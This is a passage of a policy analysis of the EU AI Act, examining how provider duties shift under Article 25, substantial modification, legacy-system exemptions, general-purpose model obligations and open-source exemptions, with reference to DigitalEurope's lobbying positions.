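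The new exception probably clarifies the law more than it changes it. Under the old wording, a new provider could argue that a vendor that had ruled out high-risk use was excused only from handing over documents and still owed other help. But under Recital 86 of the 2024 Act, only providers that had not ruled out a change to high-risk use were expected to cooperate. The omnibus put that reading into the article.

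In the example, the vendor would therefore no longer have a duty to help under Article 25(2) if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. This is close to DigitalEurope's 2020 argument that a supplier should not be liable for uses that its contract excluded. The rule is also reasonable in principle, because a company that sells a writing tool shouldn't have to prepare for every use it has forbidden.

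However, an employer that ignores the ban still becomes the provider, and it may lack the information to carry out a provider's duties properly. If it can't complete the assessment, it can't lawfully use the system to rank applicants and should buy one from a vendor that supports recruitment. This protects applicants only if authorities find the employers that use the system unlawfully.

The exception also fits only one of the ways a company can become a provider. It refers to changing a system "into a high-risk AI system", which makes little sense if the system was already high-risk when the vendor sold it. The vendor of such a system presumably can't use the exception to refuse help to a customer that rebrands or substantially modifies it.

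The exception's wording creates another problem because it makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence under which the original provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a vendor that bans high-risk use could refuse to help but would remain the provider. The legislators probably didn't intend this, since the explanation at the end of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents.

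Schnurr raises further questions that the omnibus left open. The Act doesn't specify where the vendor must state the ban, or whether the vendor must also enforce it with technical safeguards. A vendor that is exempt from the duty in Article 25(2) may still have to help as a component supplier under Article 25(4), which has no such exception.

### Systems already on the market

The meaning of "substantial modification" also affects which older systems are exempt. Article 111(2) generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

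Under EU product law, the rules that apply to a product normally depend on when that individual unit reaches the market. If a manufacturer sold two identical scanners with high-risk AI, one in July 2028 and one in September, only the September scanner would have to comply, because the rules for such products start to apply on 2 August 2028.

A recital in the Commission's omnibus proposal would instead extend the exemption to later units of the same type and model if one unit was on the market before the deadline. DIGITALEUROPE supported this but wanted it in Article 111 itself, since a recital would not give companies and authorities enough certainty. It argued that the idea of an individual unit suits software badly because suppliers distribute and update software through complex channels. It also pointed to vehicles, machinery and medical devices, which take a long time to develop, certify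 and produce.

Exempting products by model has a drawback for manufacturers. As DIGITALEUROPE described the proposal, a substantial modification would require all future units and all those already in operation to comply. One update could therefore end the exemption for every scanner of that model. This explains why the association made its request for a narrower definition of substantial modification alongside this point.

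Together, the two requests would have let a manufacturer keep selling an old design for years, with regular updates, without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor with a new design would have had to meet them from the start. Manufacturers would also have had a reason to launch products just before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. DIGITALEUROPE's paper doesn't address these effects.

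The amended Article 111, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, replaces the cut-off of 2 August 2026 with the new dates on which the high-risk rules apply, and keeps the test of significant design changes. The legislators did not add protection by type or model. The article still refers to "systems", and it is unclear whether that means a design or each unit. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

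The association is more concerned about updates to these older systems. A system from before the deadline may never have had a conformity assessment under the AI Act, in which case its provider has no approved plan to cite when claiming that an update was routine.

### Guidance from the Commission

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). Both are on the Commission's list of planned guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have issued neither, so DigitalEurope has no final text to respond to. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems may help employers decide whether a use counts as recruitment, but that is a different question from whether a change is substantial.

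Schnurr wants the guidelines to give examples of changes that do and don't make a company the provider, written for engineers as well as lawyers. The examples would cover changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and human oversight. They would help DigitalEurope's members more than a general exemption for updates, because they could deal separately with a security patch, new training data and a replacement model.

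Technical standards will also matter, because a company can't easily tell whether an update affects compliance until it knows what compliance involves in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published by then. That standard covers providers' quality management systems, which are not among the requirements that the definition of substantial modification refers to.

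## General-purpose models and open-source suppliers

By 2023, ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a central issue in the negotiations on the AI Act. DigitalEurope argued that duties should go to whoever is best placed to perform them, and concluded that most duties for these models belonged with those further down the supply chain. A company that sells a recruitment tool can test it for recruitment before anyone buys it, but the developer of a GPAI model has no single use to test for.

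### DigitalEurope's position in late 2023

In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE was responding to two drafts of the AI Act. The draft from the Council, which represents the member states, would have let the Commission apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems that might serve a high-risk purpose, unless their providers explicitly ruled out such uses. Article 28b of the Parliament's draft would have given developers of foundation models duties on risk management, data governance and cybersecurity, however the models were eventually used.

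The association objected to both drafts because a model's risk depends on how it is used. A customer-service chatbot and a tool for medical diagnosis may run on the same model, and the companies that build or use them know far more about the setting than the model's developer does. DigitalEurope called deployers "best positioned to comply with the full requirements" of the Act. It argued that developers should supply documentation and be responsible only for risks in the model itself that they can control.

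The phrase "full requirements" is the weak part of this, because those requirements cover the quality of training data, which a company that merely uses a model can't see. In 2021 DigitalEurope objected to holding providers responsible for things outside their control, and the same objection applies to deployers here. It probably meant "deployers" to include companies that build products on a model, though the Act calls those companies providers.

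In October DigitalEurope called some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity "essential", provided that the requirements stayed general and indicative. Five weeks later it took a harder line in *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement of 23 November signed by 33 associations. The signatories backed member states that wanted to limit foundation-model rules to transparency. They also rejected a special category for "high-impact" models, arguing that nobody could measure the concept and that it would soon be out of date.

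Their main evidence on cost was an estimate that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. The estimate came from a study for the Commission's impact assessment, which, as DigitalEurope had pointed out in October, did not analyse the GPAI rules. It suggests that compliance is expensive for small firms that make AI products, but lighter duties for model developers wouldn't necessarily reduce that expense, and might increase it if every small firm had to repeat tests that the developer could do once.

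### The case for duties on developers

Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and other researchers made the opposing case in an April 2023 policy brief, which had 57 further signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) gives their core argument, that the law must cover the whole product cycle because the original developers choose the data and the design and should be accountable for both. If the law covered only applications, downstream companies would inherit risks that they didn't create and couldn't remove.

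artificialintelligenceact.eu's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed out that general-purpose models can surprise even their developers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on ordinary language, but it unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. Other models had repeated extremist content or shown bias against Muslims. If developers can miss such behaviour, customers with less access to the model are even less likely to find it. But the example also partly supports DigitalEurope's position, since developers can't foresee everything either.

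Downstream companies can sometimes fix inherited risks, so the claim that they can't is a little too strong. A recruitment firm that discovers a model gives older applicants lower scores could change its instructions to the model, filter the results or retrain the model on better examples. But it couldn't inspect the original training data. The developer is the "best placed" company to deal with a fault like this, because otherwise every firm with a recruitment tool based on that model would have to find and correct it separately.

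DigitalEurope's October paper was compatible with that conclusion, because it accepted that developers should be responsible for risks within their control. The remaining disagreement was about which risks developers control and whether the law should require them to reduce those risks or only describe them.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The final Act does both, depending on the model. Article 53, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires every GPAI provider to:

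- document the model's training, testing and evaluation, for authorities that ask;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties are close to what DigitalEurope wanted. It had opposed the copyright provisions, arguing that existing copyright law already dealt with the issue.

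Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can designate other models, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

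The legislators therefore adopted the category that the 33 associations had rejected, and made it measurable with a numerical threshold. The associations' other complaint, that the category would become outdated, is stronger. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ after the amendments of July 2026.

The Act also adopted only part of what the April 2023 brief recommended. Article 53 requires the developer of a model without systemic risk to explain the model's limitations, but not to correct them. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires developers to mitigate large-scale risks across the EU, which may not include a moderate bias in one company's recruitment tool. That company could receive an accurate description of the bias and still have to fix it or find another model.

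The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the firm can complain to the AI Office if the developer withholds information that the Act requires. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine GPAI providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI omnibus neither suspended nor delayed the GPAI duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

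### When a modified model has a new provider

A company that retrains a general-purpose AI model may become the provider of the modified model, whether or not it also provides a high-risk system. The Act doesn't specify how much change makes a company a provider, so in April 2025 the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on guidelines that would.

In June, after the consultation had closed, DIGITALEUROPE asked for a rule in the law itself under which a deployer would become a GPAI provider only if its modifications were substantial and produced a new model with general-purpose capabilities. It said uncertainty was deterring companies from investing in GPAI-based products, but gave no figures.

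The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July. Under them, a downstream company becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change, as an "indicative criterion", when the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. The original developer's own updates don't create a new model.

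For a model that took 3×10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold for becoming its provider through fine-tuning is 10²⁴ operations. A bank that fine-tunes it on internal documents with 10²¹ operations uses a thousandth of that amount, so it does not become the provider.

The Commission reasons that compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the comparison depends mostly on the amount of data. If the developer trained the model on 9 trillion word fragments, the bank would reach the threshold at about 3 trillion, but its fine-tuning uses only about 3 billion.

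The threshold is much lower if the bank doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The Commission generally presumes that a model that generates language is general-purpose above 10²³ operations. For a model without systemic risk, it then sets the threshold at a third of that, about 3.3×10²², which is thirty times lower than in the example. The bank is still below this threshold, but a company that used 10²³ operations would be above it, though below the ordinary one. That company could become a provider because the developer hadn't disclosed the original compute.

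### A specialised model above the line

The two tests are harder to compare for large modifications. A hospital group might retrain the same model on medical records with 1.2×10²⁴ operations, which is above the threshold. If the new version is competent only at assigning billing codes, the group isn't a GPAI provider under either test. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if training them took 10²⁴ operations.

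The new version might instead be much better at medicine but still able to translate, write code and draft letters. The Commission's criterion would then point to the hospital group as the provider. DigitalEurope's test could give either answer:

- If general abilities inherited from the original model count, the group has produced a new general-purpose model and is its provider.
- If the retraining itself must add general abilities, the group isn't a provider, because it added only medical ones.

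The second reading fits DigitalEurope's stated aim of protecting companies that adapt models for "domain-specific use cases". But it would leave nobody with GPAI duties for a very large amount of new training data.

Those duties are fairly light for a model of this size. The hospital group would document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary would cover only the data it had added. But if a company's changes to a model with systemic risk cross the threshold, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few current modifications might reach the threshold.

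### What a compute test misses

The amount of compute used to modify a model doesn't measure the modification's effect. A short fine-tuning run can weaken a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests while using far less than a third of the original compute. A company can also give a model new tools without training it at all. But a long training run on data much like the original may change very little.

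The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It prefers compute for now because companies, especially small ones, can estimate it fairly easily. As the compute threshold is only indicative, the Commission could presumably still treat a company below it as a provider if the company's changes to a model significantly increased systemic risk.

In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE accepted compute as a useful first filter for identifying general-purpose AI models, but not as a durable measure on its own. It wanted authorities to also consider a model's generality, range of functions and risk context. BSA (2025), a software industry group, also urged the Commission to move away from rigid compute thresholds.

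That criticism is sound, but in tension with the association's wish for legal certainty. A company can calculate compute before it starts training, but may not know how general or risky the model is until afterwards. DigitalEurope's own test would also miss a short training run that weakens a model's refusals, since that doesn't produce a new general-purpose model. Elsewhere in the same paper, the association itself relied on a compute threshold when it wanted models already on the market to stay exempt from most GPAI rules until someone modified them beyond that threshold. Under the Act, models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

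Under the guidelines, a company can become the provider of a GPAI model that it hasn't modified. This happens if a developer first supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but the company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. The company then has duties concerning training it didn't carry out and may know little about. DigitalEurope's June proposal would have prevented this, because the company hasn't modified the model. It would also have left the model without a provider responsible for it in the EU.

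DIGITALEUROPE did not repeat its request on modified models in February 2026, although it referred readers to its 2025 recommendations in general. It didn't explain the omission. The guidelines may have removed most of the worry about ordinary fine-tuning, or the association may have been concentrating on the delay to the high-risk rules. The omnibus added no test for modified models to Article 53, so the one-third criterion still depends on guidelines that the Commission can revise and that don't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

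### Exemptions for open-source models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameter values it learned in training, under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to exempt open-source components, except foundation models and components of prohibited or high-risk systems. DIGITALEUROPE asked for foundation models released under open-source "or similarly permissive licences" to be exempt too, with only minimal provisions for their developers.

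It argued that few companies can afford to train such models, so European researchers and smaller firms need access to models made by others. Publishing a model also lets more people look for security flaws and biases. These are advantages, but a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. That is a good reason to require testing before release, at least for the most capable models.

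The Act roughly matches that position. Article 53(2) exempts open models from the documentation duties, and Article 54 exempts their developers from appointing a representative in the EU. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
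| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The copyright duties remain because publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used. For a model to qualify as open, its developer must also publish information about its architecture and use.

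### Which licences count as open

Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT place few or no restrictions on how people use a model. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) add rules against harmful or unethical uses. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked for confirmation that RAILs qualify for the open-source exemption, so that developers who include safeguards aren't worse off than those who don't.

The Commission's guidelines partly grant this. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may contain safety terms for areas where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on using a model to design weapons would probably be allowed, but a ban on use by the developer's competitors wouldn't. RAIL licences have varying terms, so some may qualify and others may not.

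The guidelines are stricter about commercial restrictions. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission once a service exceeds a certain number of users. Meta, a DigitalEurope member, set a user threshold of this kind in its Llama 4 licence. The term "similarly permissive" in the 2023 request might well have covered that licence.

Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for access to the model, make users buy support, or offer the model only on their own website with advertising. They may sell optional services alongside a model that is free to use.

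### Open models inside proprietary products

DIGITALEUROPE also asked in 2025 that open components keep their exemption when a company builds them into a proprietary system, even if the company retrains them first. The law already seems to allow this for components that aren't retrained, because the exemption in Article 53(2) depends on how the developer released the model, and the company's later product doesn't change that. The guidelines likewise treat the developer as the provider of the model and the company as the provider of the system.

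A customer that retrains a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it keeps the modified model closed, it can't rely on the original developer's open-source exemption for its own changes. It still doesn't have to document the original training, unless the model has systemic risk. This gives DigitalEurope most of what it asked for, though through guidelines rather than the amendment it wanted.

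The exemption for the model doesn't extend to a high-risk product built on it. A firm that sells a recruitment tool based on an open model has all the duties of a high-risk provider once those rules apply. The main objection to the exemption is that the firm may have to meet these duties without the information that the developer of a closed model would owe it. The 2023 brief by Kak and colleagues didn't deal with open source separately, as Open Future notes, but its argument about inherited risks applies here too.

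Such a firm has some information about the model, because the developer of an open model must publish at least its capabilities, limitations, types of input and output, and the technical means for integrating it. The firm can also run the model on its own computers and test it much more thoroughly than it could test a closed model through an online service. It may still lack the developer's test results and a detailed account of the training data. A large bank could probably make up for some of this with its own tests, but a small firm would find that difficult.

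Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers, may fill part of the gap. It exempts open-source tools, services, processes and components "other than general-purpose AI models". So the developer of an open GPAI model, though exempt from the general duty to inform companies that build on it, must still agree to help those that build high-risk systems.

It is hard to see how this will work for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting the developer. Standard terms published with the model might be enough, particularly if the AI Office recommends suitable ones. The omnibus also made the rules less clear for narrower open models, such as one that only recognises speech, because it brought AI models under Article 25(4) without adding them to the open-source exception. Such a model probably still falls under the exception as a "component", since the exception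 would otherwise not need to exclude general-purpose models by name.
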